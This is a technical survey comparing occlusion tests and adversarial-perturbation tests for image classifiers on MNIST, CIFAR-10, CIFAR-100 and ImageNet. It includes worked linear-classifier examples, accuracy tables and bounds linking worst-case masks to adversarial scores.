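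The high score under 1-pixel stripes depends on the black fill. The stripes cover about half of the ink, which is a tenth of all pixels, and leave the black background unchanged. Tsybina and colleagues inverted a similar number of pixels, but chose them at random, so the background changed too. Their convolutional network, also modelled on LeNet-5 and trained on clean digits, fell to chance once 15% of the pixels were inverted. Most of the inverted pixels become white specks on the background. The network had fewer training images than Coutinho and colleagues' LeNet-5, but it still scored above 96% on clean digits, so the specks must be the main cause of the drop. The transformer was more accurate, scoring about 69% with 20% of the pixels inverted and 43% with 30%.

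### CIFAR-10 with the centre missing

Yilmaz published the classic CIFAR-10 result in 2015. His network was trained on ordinary images, and its accuracy fell to chance when zeros replaced the middle 50% of each test image. If the hidden region was a square, only a border about 5 pixels wide remained.

He reported no results for corner masks because he considered them easier. They would be easier for his network, which had one layer of filters and combined their outputs separately within each quadrant of the image before passing them to a linear classifier. A centre mask damages the outputs from all four quadrants, while a quadrant mask would wipe out the outputs from one and leave the rest nearly intact. Modern networks don't divide the image this way, so they may not show the same difference between centre and corner masks.

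Yilmaz also added masked copies of every training image, using all four mask sizes, and retrained only the final classifier. Accuracy on the masked test images rose greatly although the filters hadn't changed, so the filters' outputs must have carried evidence that the original classifier hadn't used. But the new training masks had the same position, sizes and fill as the test masks, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would handle masks that differ in any of these.

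His main proposal was a feedback step in which the network predicts a class, finds the most similar stored pattern for that class, and blends that pattern into its intermediate values before predicting again. About 50 stored patterns per class and three rounds gave most of the benefit. With 33% of the image hidden, feedback made accuracy up to twice as high, and it did not lower accuracy on clean images.

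The method does not need to find the mask, whereas some later methods try to locate the obstacle. One of these is TDMPNet, a 2020 network that *OASIC* cites as a forerunner. It estimates which parts of the object are visible and suppresses features from the rest.

Results from 2025 or 2026 that can be compared directly with Yilmaz's are hard to find. Marcu's basic residual network from 2022 scored 40.59% with a rectangle hiding 30% of the image, but Yilmaz hid more of the image, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference is progress. Other work uses different patterns. *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* (2021) divides CIFAR-10 images into squares 1 to 8 pixels wide and turns each one grey with a given probability, so its tests vary both the amount hidden and the size of the hidden squares.

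### Convolutional networks and transformers on larger images

The Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) benchmark by Kassaw and colleagues gives the best evidence on real obstacles. As a group, transformers were more accurate than convolutional networks on the occluded images, and newer convolutional networks were more accurate than older ones. Individual models can be exceptions. For example, VGG-16 narrowly beat ViT-B with up to half of the object hidden.

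The gap between networks and people was widest under "diffuse" occlusion, where the object shows through holes in something like a fence or foliage. The gap was largest for convolutional networks, even though they don't cut the image into patches as Swin does. Fine patterns contaminate nearly every patch, which may explain why Swin handles them worse than coarse ones, but convolutional networks must have another weakness.

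*OASIC* offers the possible explanation that convolutional methods are limited by their local view, since each early feature depends on a small neighbourhood of the image. When an object is behind a fence, nearly every neighbourhood contains some fence. A transformer can compare distant patches from its first layer, which should make it easier to combine the object's scattered visible pieces.

The other possible explanation for the transformers' resistance to occlusion is training. *OASIC* attributes much of this resistance to pretraining without labels, which often requires the network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. Comparing a transformer pretrained this way with an ordinary convolutional network mixes the effects of architecture and pretraining. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Tsybina and colleagues trained their small transformer from scratch and it still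 beat their convolutional network by 13 points at 50% occlusion. But those two networks also differed in size and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either.

According to *OASIC*, a 2021 paper by Naseer and colleagues found that vision transformers keep their accuracy under partial occlusion, but Kassaw and colleagues found that they lose it when the occlusion is strong or structured.

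*Collapse of Patches* (2025) ranks an image's patches by how useful they are and leaves out the least useful first. Its transformer still had 70.6% accuracy with 78% of the patches omitted. Omitting them also cut the computation in the network's attention step by 95%, because that computation grows with the square of the number of patches.

This figure doesn't mean that the network can cope with an obstacle covering 78% of the view. The test omitted the patches the network needed least, put nothing in their place, and used the same ranking as in training. A real obstacle hides useful and useless patches alike and adds its own texture. A second transformer, trained with patches in random order, was less accurate at every level.

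### Why the results don't form a league table

The rows below bring together results that someone might be tempted to rank.

| Source | Images | Mask and fill | Hidden | Training images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coutinho and colleagues | MNIST | 1-pixel stripes, black | 50% of image | Clean digits | LeNet-5 97.4 |
| Coutinho and colleagues | MNIST | 10-pixel stripes, black | 50% of image | Clean digits | LeNet-5 17.8 |
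| Coutinho and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 3-pixel stripes, black | 50% of image | Clean clothing images | LeNet-5 68.9 |
| Tsybina and colleagues | Black-and-white MNIST | Second digit in a random corner, white | Roughly 5–10% of image | Digits shrunk to 10–100% and moved | Convolutional network 55, transformer 68 |
| Yilmaz | CIFAR-10 | Centre, zeros | 50% of image | Clean photographs | About 10 (chance) |
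| Kassaw and colleagues | Video frames | Real objects | More than half of object | Blended pairs of images | Swin 77.2, people 80.0 |
| *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* | Military vehicles | Small discs, grey | Average over 0–100% of image | Vehicle photographs | Fully trained CLIP 41.5 |
| Dalal and colleagues | OpenSprayer | Everything except one enlarged patch | Nearly all of image | Whole images | Four networks' average 70.2 (chance 50) |

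With half of each image hidden, LeNet-5 scored 97.4% and Yilmaz's network scored about 10%. These scores don't show that LeNet-5 is more robust, because the two tests used different masks. The narrow stripes in the LeNet-5 test leave part of every pen stroke visible and blend into MNIST's background, while the centre mask in Yilmaz's test is a conspicuous block that usually covers much of the subject.

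The hidden fractions aren't all measured the same way. Kassaw and colleagues report how much of the object is hidden, rather than how much of the image, and the CLIP score is an average over every level of occlusion.

Differences in clean accuracy can look like differences in robustness. Coutinho and colleagues used the same network design and the same masks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which makes it possible to see how much this matters. Under 3-pixel stripes with 3-pixel gaps, LeNet-5 scored 78.8% on digits and 68.9% on clothing. But it was already less accurate on clothing under the lightest stripes, which are 1 pixel wide and 10 apart and do little damage. Dividing by the accuracy under those light stripes gives:

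| Pattern (width, spacing) | MNIST accuracy (%) | Fashion-MNIST accuracy (%) | MNIST retained (%) | Fashion-MNIST retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light stripes (1, 10) | 98.2 | 85.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Stripes (3, 3) | 78.8 | 68.9 | 80 | 81 |
| Stripes (5, 3) | 41.9 | 36.2 | 43 | 42 |
| Grid (3, 3) | 38.4 | 38.1 | 39 | 45 |
| Grid (5, 3) | 21.1 | 30.0 | 21 | 35 |

The network retained almost the same share of its accuracy on both datasets under stripes, so nearly all of the 10-point gap arose because the clothing was harder to classify even without a mask. It retained a larger share on clothing under grids, perhaps because the broad shapes of shirts and trousers survive a grid better than thin pen strokes do. No single correction for clean accuracy would therefore make the two datasets comparable under every mask.

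Training on masked images can reverse the ranking of networks within one dataset. *OASIC* fine-tuned copies of the same transformer on car images partly covered by grey masks. Each copy had a different maximum for the share of the image covered, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Each did best on test images with about as much hidden as its training maximum. If a test uses only one mask size, the top-scoring network may simply be the one whose training masks were closest to that size.

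Training masks also differ in colour. King and colleagues trained networks with 16-pixel squares that were either black or in colours taken from the image itself. A table entry such as "trained with masks" could refer to either version, but only the black masks give a network practice with the black squares that many tests use.

*Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* proposes that training on masked images may improve resistance to occlusion without raising accuracy on ordinary test sets, because those sets contain so little occlusion. Two networks with equal accuracy on unmodified images can therefore differ widely in accuracy when a quadrant is hidden.

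A published score is therefore a poor baseline for a new quadrant test. A better baseline is a publicly available network, or LeNet-5 retrained on clean MNIST, run on the tester's own images with the same four masks and fill. Any difference then comes from the classifiers and how they were trained.

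## Why neither test can stand in for the other

Occlusion scores are hard to compare with each other when the masks differ. They are even harder to compare with adversarial scores, because for most photographs the two tests never use the same altered image.

### How far each test moves the image

If the top-left quadrant of a CIFAR-10 photograph is an even mid-grey (0.5), painting it black changes 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 of the image's 3,072 values by 0.5 each. The Euclidean distance between the two images is therefore 0.5 × √768, or about 13.9. Under the usual adversarial budget, all 3,072 values can change, each by at most 8/255, so the distance is at most 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74.

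Real quadrants vary in colour and brightness, unlike an even grey one. If the green and blue channels have roughly the same mean and spread as the red, a black quadrant mask typically moves a photograph by about 15. A mask in the dataset's mean colour moves it by about 7, which is still four times as far as the adversary is allowed to move it.

The adversarial test lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255. A masked photograph stays within that limit only if every hidden value was already that close to the mask's fill value, as when a black mask covers a patch of night sky, and such a mask barely changes the image. The occlusion test doesn't include the adversary's images, because they slightly change nearly every visible pixel, while a mask changes only the pixels it covers.

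On MNIST, an adversarial perturbation can move an image further than occlusion usually does. A black quadrant mask typically moves a digit by about 4.7, whereas an adversarial budget of 0.3 at each of 784 pixels allows a distance of 8.4. Distance is therefore no reason to call the occlusion test harder. The direction of the change matters more, and a linear classifier shows why.

### A classifier that survives three hidden quadrants

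Suppose a classifier sorts 32×32 greyscale images into two classes, A and B. It assigns each pixel a fixed sign s, either +1 or −1, with equal numbers of each in every quadrant. Its score is the sum of s·x over all 1,024 pixels, where x is the pixel's value. It outputs A if the score is positive and B if it is negative.

Let every image of class A have pixels x = 0.5 + 0.02s, so each pixel is either 0.52 or 0.48 and the image looks almost uniformly grey. The 0.5 terms cancel because the signs balance, which leaves a score of 1,024 × 0.02 = 20.48. For the same reason, a flat fill of any colour adds nothing to the score.

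| Change to the image | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.48 | A |
| Any one quadrant hidden | 15.36 | A |
| Any three quadrants hidden | 5.12 | A |
| +0.03 or −0.03 at random at each pixel | 20.48, give or take 0.96 | A |
| 0.03s subtracted at each pixel | −10.24 | B |

Images of class B, with pixels 0.5 − 0.02s, behave the same way with the signs reversed. The classifier therefore scores 100% under every quadrant mask, even with three quadrants hidden, but 0% against an adversary that can change each pixel by up to 0.03, slightly less than the usual 8/255.

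Hiding pixels removes evidence, so the score shrinks towards zero in proportion to the hidden area but doesn't change sign. An adversarial attack reverses the evidence by changing each pixel's contribution from +0.02 to −0.01, and across all 1,024 pixels these small changes add up to a wrong answer. The attack moves the image by a distance of only 0.96, while blacking out one quadrant moves it by about 8 without changing the answer.

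Random noise of the same size as the attack is harmless because its effects on the score mostly cancel. The score's standard deviation under the noise is 0.03 × √1,024 = 0.96, so the noise would have to shift the score by more than 21 standard deviations to cause a wrong answer.

### A classifier that reads one corner

The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. Suppose every image of class A has a white 8×8 square in its top-left corner and every image of class B has a black one. A classifier adds up x − 0.5 over those 64 pixels, ignores the other 960, and outputs A if the total is positive.

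The total is +32 for class A and −32 for class B. Changing every pixel by 0.03 can shift the total by at most 64 × 0.03 = 1.92, so no attack within that budget can succeed. But a black mask over the corner makes every A image look like a B, and accuracy falls to 50% if the classes are equally common.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean over four black quadrant masks (%) | Right under all four masks (%) | Accuracy at a budget of 0.03 (%) |
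|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every pixel | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Reads one corner | 100 | 87.5 | 50 | 100 |

A tester who ran only the occlusion test would choose the classifier that an adversary can always fool, and one who ran only the adversarial test would choose the classifier that fails half the time when there is a sticker in the corner.

Both classifiers are exaggerated, but real networks show both behaviors to some degree. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to small shifts adding up over many pixels, and the OpenSprayer networks that Dalal and colleagues tested could often identify the class from a 20×20 patch.

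### Random noise and worst-case noise

The gap between random and adversarial changes grows with the number of pixels. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how fast. Let r* be the shortest change, in Euclidean length, that alters the classifier's answer on an image with d values. If a tester instead moves the image in a direction drawn at random, the answer typically changes only after a distance of about

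√d · ‖r*‖

For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. The paper also covers cases in between, where an adversary looks for the worst change but may only combine m randomly drawn patterns. The distance is then about √(d/m) · ‖r*‖, so with m equal to 1% of d, the adversary needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one.

For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues prove that the true distance lies, with high probability, between two multiples of this estimate. The multiples are close to 1 when m is at least a few hundred, but much further apart for a single random direction, so √d gives only a rough scale in that case.

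For other classifiers, the proof assumes that the boundary between the image's class and each nearby class is smooth and bends very little. The paper defines curvature as 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its tightest point. The curvature multiplied by the distance to the boundary must stay below roughly 0.2·m/d. The subspace of permitted changes must also be chosen at random, and the result holds with high probability over that choice, not for every subspace.

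These conditions are strict, and Fawzi and colleagues didn't measure the curvature of real networks directly because it is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. They plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat, and tested the prediction on 1,000 images per network. As m fell from d to d/100, the measured distance averaged 1.00 to 1.05 times the predicted distance for LeNet on MNIST, and 1.00 to 1.10 times for LeNet on CIFAR-10. The rule was therefore accurate on average for networks of that period, though individual images varied more as m shrank.

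The pixel-reading classifier above fits the rule. Its shortest successful change moves each of 1,024 pixels by 0.02, which gives a length of 0.64. The typical distance in a random direction is therefore 32 × 0.64 = 20.48. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, would move every pixel by 0.64, more than the 0.5 or so that separates mid-grey from black or white.

A quadrant mask differs from both of these changes. It confines the change to a quarter of the values, but they form a fixed block of neighbours instead of a random subspace, and the fill determines each new value. In the linear example, an adversary who could choose the values inside one quadrant could bring the score to zero by changing each of the 256 pixels by 0.08. This change has length 1.28, twice that of the shortest change, as √(d/m) = √4 predicts. A flat fill in the same quadrant can never change the answer.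 The adversary's advantage comes from choosing the values, so a good score under a fixed fill is little evidence of how well the classifier would withstand an adversary who can choose them.

The theorem doesn't cover fixed, structured patterns, but one demonstration suggests that something similar holds for them. Fawzi and colleagues searched only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, which gave the search 228 times fewer dimensions than the image. They still found an imperceptible change that made the network give the wrong label.

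### The bound that does hold

One inequality links the tests when the adversary's permitted changes are the tester's masks. Suppose that an adversary studies the classifier and then picks, for each image, any mask from a stated list. The image counts as correct only if the classifier is right under every mask on the list. This can't happen more often than being right under one particular mask k, so

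adversarial accuracy over the list = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ rᵢⱼ ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢₖ = aₖ

Accuracy against this adversary therefore can't be higher than accuracy under any one permitted mask. In the invented test with four quadrants, accuracy was 70% with the bottom-left quadrant hidden, but it would be 52% against the adversary, which is the classifier's worst-of-set accuracy.

Accuracy under a single mask doesn't give a lower bound on accuracy against an adversary who can choose among several masks. The same classifier scored 80% with the top-right quadrant hidden, but its adversarial accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. An occlusion test can therefore expose a weakness to masks chosen by an adversary, but a high score doesn't rule one out.

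The bound also holds only if the attack budget permits the masks. A budget of 8/255 excludes nearly every quadrant mask on a photograph, so the occlusion score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the adversarial score. The two linear classifiers show that either score can be higher, since one classifier scores 100% under the masks and 0% under attack, and the other scores 50% under one mask and 100% under attack.

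### Adversarially trained networks on corrupted digits

Real networks show the same lack of connection when developers train them for one kind of robustness and test them for another. To create *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 preset corruptions, chosen from a pool of 31, to the MNIST test digits. They set the severity of each corruption so that it made convolutional networks less accurate but left the digits readable.

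The tests covered a small convolutional network trained on clean digits and three networks trained on adversarial examples. One of the three has its own design (A below). The other two share a design (B), but one was trained against PGD attacks and the other against attacks produced by a generative network (GAN).

| Corruption | Plain (%) | PGD, design A (%) | PGD, design B (%) | GAN, design B (%) |
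|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.22 | 98.40 | 98.45 | 98.93 |
| Spatter | 97.76 | 96.00 | 95.57 | 95.96 |
| Dotted line | 98.09 | 93.15 | 88.92 | 91.55 |
| Zigzag | 91.79 | 70.09 | 76.00 | 82.07 |
| Stripe | 91.47 | 62.54 | 80.20 | 76.31 |
| Brightness | 97.32 | 44.64 | 10.36 | 31.03 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 65.21 | 50.08 | 62.31 |
| Impulse noise | 95.20 | 57.47 | 55.72 | 50.26 |
| Shot noise | 98.26 | 98.05 | 98.16 | 98.38 |
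| Glass blur | 94.01 | 93.93 | 94.19 | 94.74 |
| Motion blur | 93.67 | 93.53 | 92.42 | 92.95 |
| Shear | 97.68 | 97.02 | 97.36 | 97.39 |
| Scale | 96.01 | 85.93 | 91.91 | 92.30 |
| Rotate | 93.73 | 91.51 | 91.45 | 92.52 |
| Translate | 56.33 | 53.75 | 60.36 | 58.88 |
| Canny edges | 67.17 | 79.76 | 80.54 | 82.62 |
| **Mean accuracy** | 91.21 | 80.06 | 78.86 | 81.14 |
| **Relative mean corruption error** | 100 | 449 | 579 | 497 |

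The adversarially trained networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as the plain one. (The published means count the clean digits as a sixteenth condition. Without them, the plain network's mean accuracy is 90.68%.) Two other kinds of network that earlier papers had proposed as defences also did worse than the plain one, with mean accuracies of 77.60% and 82.46%.

Relative corruption error compares how much each network loses. With E for the error rate, f for the tested network, b for the plain network and c for the corruption,

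relative CE = (E_c(f) − E_clean(f)) / (E_c(b) − E_clean(b))

The stripe corruption raises the error of PGD design A from 1.60% to 37.46%, an increase of 35.86 points, and the plain network's from 0.78% to 8.53%, an increase of 7.75 points. The first increase is about 4.6 times the second. The last row of the table is the average of such ratios over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage.

This average exaggerates the difference. The plain network loses only 1.9 points on brightness, and dividing by that small loss gives PGD design B a ratio of 46 for this corruption. That ratio makes up more than half of design B's total, and leaving it out would lower the average from 579 to 289. The gap is smaller in mean accuracy, but the plain network is ahead on both measures.

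The benchmark has no corner or quadrant mask. Its closest test to occlusion is spatter, which covers small regions with random splotches, and there the adversarially trained networks lose only about 2 points more than the plain one. Their large losses are on zigzag, which draws bright lines over the digit, and stripe, which inverts the pixels in a vertical band down the middle. Neither hides a region the way a black mask does. *MNIST-C* therefore shows that resistance to small changes at every pixel need not carry over to preset changes of other kinds, but it does not prove that adversarial training harms performance under occlusion.

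Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work that offers an explanation. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a network can learn to treat values below about 0.5 as black and higher values as white. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, and the threshold removes both changes. Only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes remain open to attack. Thresholding therefore produces a high adversarial score without improving the network's recognition of digits.

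Thresholding would also explain why one network fell to chance on brightness, if the extra brightness lifted the background past the threshold and turned the whole image white. But thresholding can't explain all the results. The stripe's inverted pixels fall on the other side of the threshold for any network, so thresholding explains why adversarial training gave no protection against the stripe, but not why it made the results worse. A capsule network (which groups features into vectors), one of the two other defences, also dropped to 19.67% on brightness without adversarial training.

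The exact fill value matters in an occlusion test on such a network, because thresholding would make a grey of 0.45 act as black and a grey of 0.55 act as white. Black is the safer main choice, and a tester who adds a grey should try one value on each side of 0.5.

Photographs have few pure black or white pixels, so thresholding helps little on CIFAR-10. According to Mu and Gilmer, adversarial training greatly improved results on CIFAR-10-C, a similar set of corruptions for photographs. The same training method can therefore improve results on preset corruptions for one dataset and worsen them for another.

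Training directly on corruptions didn't reliably improve accuracy on unseen ones either. When Mu and Gilmer fine-tuned the plain network on 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Accuracy on stripe fell from 91.47% to 75.36% when stripe was the one left out, while fine-tuning on stripe itself raised it to 99.28%.

### Training on masks and training on attacks

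The most direct evidence comes from running both tests on the same networks. Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020) did this in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*. They trained PyramidNet-200, a large convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 32×32 photographs, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Their occlusion test covers the centre of each image with a black square half as wide as the image, hiding 25% of the pixels. Their adversarial test uses the one-step fast gradient sign method with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

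The training methods include CutMix and MixUp, which combine pairs of images, and Cutout, which blanks out a square at a random position in each training image. Label smoothing leaves the images unchanged but trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence in the right class. The table lists accuracies calculated from the published error rates.

| Training | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 attacked (%) | CIFAR-100 centre hidden (%) | ImageNet clean (%) | ImageNet attacked (%) | ImageNet centre hidden (%) |
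|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6 | 15.8 | 27.8 | 76.3 | 8.2 | 54.0 |
| Cutout | 83.5 | 8.9 | 73.0 | 77.1 | 11.5 | 70.3 |
| CutMix | 85.8 | 11.1 | 67.8 | 78.4 | 31.0 | 69.9 |
| MixUp | 84.4 | 36.2 | 43.2 | 77.4 | 24.4 | 55.8 |
| Label smoothing | 83.3 | 17.2 | 25.6 | 77.7 | 26.4 | 55.7 |
| Adversarial training | 73.2 | 48.2 | 6.4 | – | – | – |

On CIFAR-100, Cutout raised accuracy on masked images by 45 points but lowered it under adversarial attack by 7. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 32 points but lowered it on masked images by 21. A tester who used either score in place of the other would have ranked these two networks in the wrong order.

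The adversarially trained network's lower clean accuracy explains little of its drop in accuracy under the mask. With the centre hidden, the ordinary network retained 33% of its clean accuracy, and the adversarially trained one retained 9%. Adversarial logit pairing, a variant that also trains the network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked copy, did similarly badly, at 7.7%.

The result in that row may not generalise. The networks trained on attacks were trained with a different optimiser from the rest, and Chun and colleagues tested only one fill and one position, so the black square itself may have caused part of the loss. Jain and colleagues found about the same missingness bias in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as in an ordinary one, so their result gives no reason to expect such a large loss on ImageNet. The attacks used in training also made small changes to every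 pixel, and training against adversarial rectangles could give different results.

Cutout's advantage should be given less weight too. *CutMix* (2019), the paper that introduced the method of that name, gives Cutout's square as 16×16 on CIFAR and 112×112 on ImageNet. If Chun and colleagues kept those sizes, as their matching clean error rates suggest, Cutout trained with squares exactly the size of those in the test. CutMix's results are more interesting because the method pastes in parts of other photographs, so its networks never saw a blank square in training. *CutMix* tested networks on ImageNet with hidden squares of different sizes, and then with everything outside the square hidden. In both tests CutMix did almost as well as Cutout, while MixUp helped only slightly.

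Training on masked images has a less consistent effect on accuracy under this attack. Cutout and CutMix lowered it on CIFAR-100 but raised it on ImageNet, where CutMix increased it from 8.2% to 31.0%. *CutMix* reports the same ImageNet figures, apart from rounding, so the two papers don't confirm each other independently.

One-step attacks are also too weak to measure robustness reliably. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step examples looked nearly immune to one-step attacks but failed completely against PGD. The adversarially trained network in the table was both trained and tested on one-step attacks, so its 48.2% may be far too high. Adding label smoothing to Cutout on CIFAR-100 raised accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 22.2% but left accuracy under the mask at 73.0%. Chun and colleagues attribute the gain to less confident predictions. Lower confidence can make a one-step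 attack less effective without moving the class boundaries much further from the images, so a stronger attack might remove most of the gain.

Training on random noise gave the result the √d rule would suggest. It raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-100 images from 25% to 45%, but accuracy fell from 15.8% to 14.9% under attack and from 27.8% to 26.8% under the mask.

Adversarial training didn't improve general robustness here, although it reportedly did on CIFAR-10-C. Over 75 preset corruptions of CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained network averaged 48% accuracy and the ordinary one 55%. The adversarially trained network lost fewer points from its clean accuracy (25 against 29), but that accuracy was much lower to begin with.

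The two goals don't always conflict. Combining Cutout with label smoothing and ShakeDrop, which adds noise inside the network during training, gave 86.5% accuracy on clean images, 30.4% under attack and 73.7% under the mask, all higher than with ordinary training. But the attack was so weak that only the result under the mask shows real resistance to the change being tested.

### The best adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10

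Later work on adversarial accuracy uses much stronger attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, and counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all of them. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 entry at a budget of 8/255 had 73.71% adversarial accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. An ordinarily trained network had 0.0% and 94.78%. The network Mądry and colleagues trained, the leading defence in 2017, had 44.04% and 87.14%.

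The best entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which examines how adversarial accuracy grows with network size and with the amount and quality of training data. The network trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as the real ones. Even so, for about one in five of the images it classified correctly, a change within the budget could make it misclassify the image.

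Two newer papers report higher figures that weren't on the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 95.76%. They trained a vision transformer on a mix of real and synthetic images. In a smaller version of the experiment, accuracy under PGD was 57% without synthetic images and 74% when they made up 90% of the mix.

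Their result also shows that an architecture's rank in one test doesn't determine its rank in the other. Transformers had already done well on occluded photographs, but until then WideResNets, a family of wide convolutional networks, had held the top places for adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports an adversarial accuracy of 76.4%, the highest figure but also the least certain. The method replaces the last step of a trained network with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class and picks the nearest. On the network from Bartoldson and colleagues, this raised adversarial accuracy by 2.3 points over a baseline that Wang re-measured at 74.1%, and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

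The test used a quarter of the test images, which gives a standard error of about 0.8 points. The typical examples depend partly on the other images in the batch, and the answer can jump abruptly, so ordinary gradient attacks fail. Wang therefore built an attack protocol that uses smoother stand-ins for the network. This is better than relying on AutoAttack alone, but other researchers may still find a stronger attack.

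An adversarial score is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack, just as accuracy under one mask is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst mask. RobustBench lists a network that scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. Another network's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy in most cases. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and finds none that matches its counterpart's clean accuracy at 8/255. The directly matched pairs differ by 4.8 to 7.8 points, so a robust network will probably start an occlusion test several points behind. The comparison used published network parameters, and a tester could do the same to measure how accurately one of the leading networks classifies images with a quadrant hidden.

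### Why MNIST and CIFAR-10 have different budgets

Adversarial scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable because the perturbation budgets differ. The usual budget for MNIST is 0.3, nearly ten times the 8/255 (about 0.031) used for CIFAR-10. MNIST images have more contrast, so they remain recognizable under larger changes.

An adversary with budget ε can darken a light pixel by ε and lighten a dark one by ε, which removes up to 2ε of the contrast between them. On MNIST, where ink is about 1 and background about 0, a budget of 0.3 can shrink that difference to 0.4, and the digit is still easy to read. In a photograph, neighbouring regions often differ by much less. The red channel in CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an adversary with a budget of 0.3 could erase most edges. With a budget of 8/255, the adversary can remove only 0.06 of contrast, and a person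 would seldom notice.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows how quickly the accuracy of an 18-layer network with PGD training on CIFAR-10 falls under AutoAttack as the budget grows.

| Budget | As a decimal | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.031 | 46.95 |
| 12/255 | 0.047 | 33.30 |
| 16/255 | 0.063 | 22.29 |
| 32/255 | 0.125 | 11.48 |

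At a budget of 32/255, the network scores barely above the 10% chance level, and that budget is less than half of MNIST's. So the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues reported on MNIST under their strongest attack doesn't mean that their method worked twice as well on digits as on photographs.

The number of classes and the size of the images matter too.

| Dataset | Budget | Greatest Euclidean distance | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Source |
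|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.4 | 89.3 | Mądry and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.7 | 73.7 | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 1.7 | 42.7 | RobustBench |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.1 (at 224×224) | 60.6 | Wang |

The best leaderboard scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ by 31 points, even though the images are the same size and the attack can change each pixel value by the same amount. Part of this gap exists before any attack, because the CIFAR-100 network classifies only 75.2% of clean images correctly. Wu and colleagues report a slightly better 44.07% under attack on CIFAR-100, and 82.45% on clean images. The ImageNet figure comes from 5,000 images tested with the same protocol as Wang's CIFAR-10 result, but the attack could change each pixel value only half as much.

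Quadrant masks avoid this problem because a quadrant is 25% of the pixels on any dataset. But the same mask can be a larger change than the adversary's budget allows on one dataset and a smaller one on another, as the MNIST and CIFAR-10 distances show. Comparing a network's accuracy drop under the mask with its drop under attack therefore doesn't reveal which kind of change it handles better, because the result depends on the budget researchers adopted for that dataset.

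## Tests in which an adversary chooses the hidden region or its contents

Several tests fall between the occlusion test and the attack on every pixel. In these tests, an adversary picks where a mask goes, what it contains, or both. Some of their scores can be compared directly because one test's adversary can do everything another's can.

### What the adversary may choose

Let h(x; m, v) be the image x with the pixels under the mask m replaced by the values v, and let r be 1 if the classifier labels an image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Each test's score is the average of the quantity in the second column over all test images.

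| Test | Result for one image | Example on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One preset mask m, fill c | r(h(x; m, c)) | Top-left quadrant, black |
| Worst of a listed set K | min over m in K of r(h(x; m, c)) | Four quadrants, black |
| Any position in P, fixed fill | min over m in P of r(h(x; m, c)) | All 289 positions of a black 16×16 square |
| Any position in P, free contents | min over m in P and all v from 0 to 1 of r(h(x; m, v)) | A 16×16 square with any pattern in it |
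| Small changes inside a region R | min over all δ from −ε to ε of r(x + R·δ) | Every pixel in the top half, by at most 8/255 |

In the last row, R is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and the altered pixels must stay between 0 and 1.

If one test allows every altered image that another allows, its true score can't be higher than the other's. The first four rows are ordered this way as long as the square's size and the fill stay the same, because the four quadrants are among the 289 positions and black is one of the patterns the adversary could draw. The last row doesn't fit this order because small changes inside a quadrant normally exclude every flat mask, though they are a special case of both free contents in that quadrant and small changes to the whole image.

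When the adversary can choose the pixels inside a rectangle, a larger rectangle is always at least as dangerous as a smaller one, because the adversary can leave the extra pixels unchanged. A larger flat mask isn't necessarily a harder test, because it overwrites every pixel it covers. For example, a 10×10 black square may cut a digit's stroke in a misleading place where a 14×14 square would hide the whole stroke.

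The linear classifier that was still correct with three quadrants hidden shows how far apart the scores can be. Its signed total over all 1,024 pixels was 20.48 for an unaltered class A image. Suppose the signs alternate like the colours of a chessboard, so that a uniform 16×16 square adds nothing to the total wherever it is placed.

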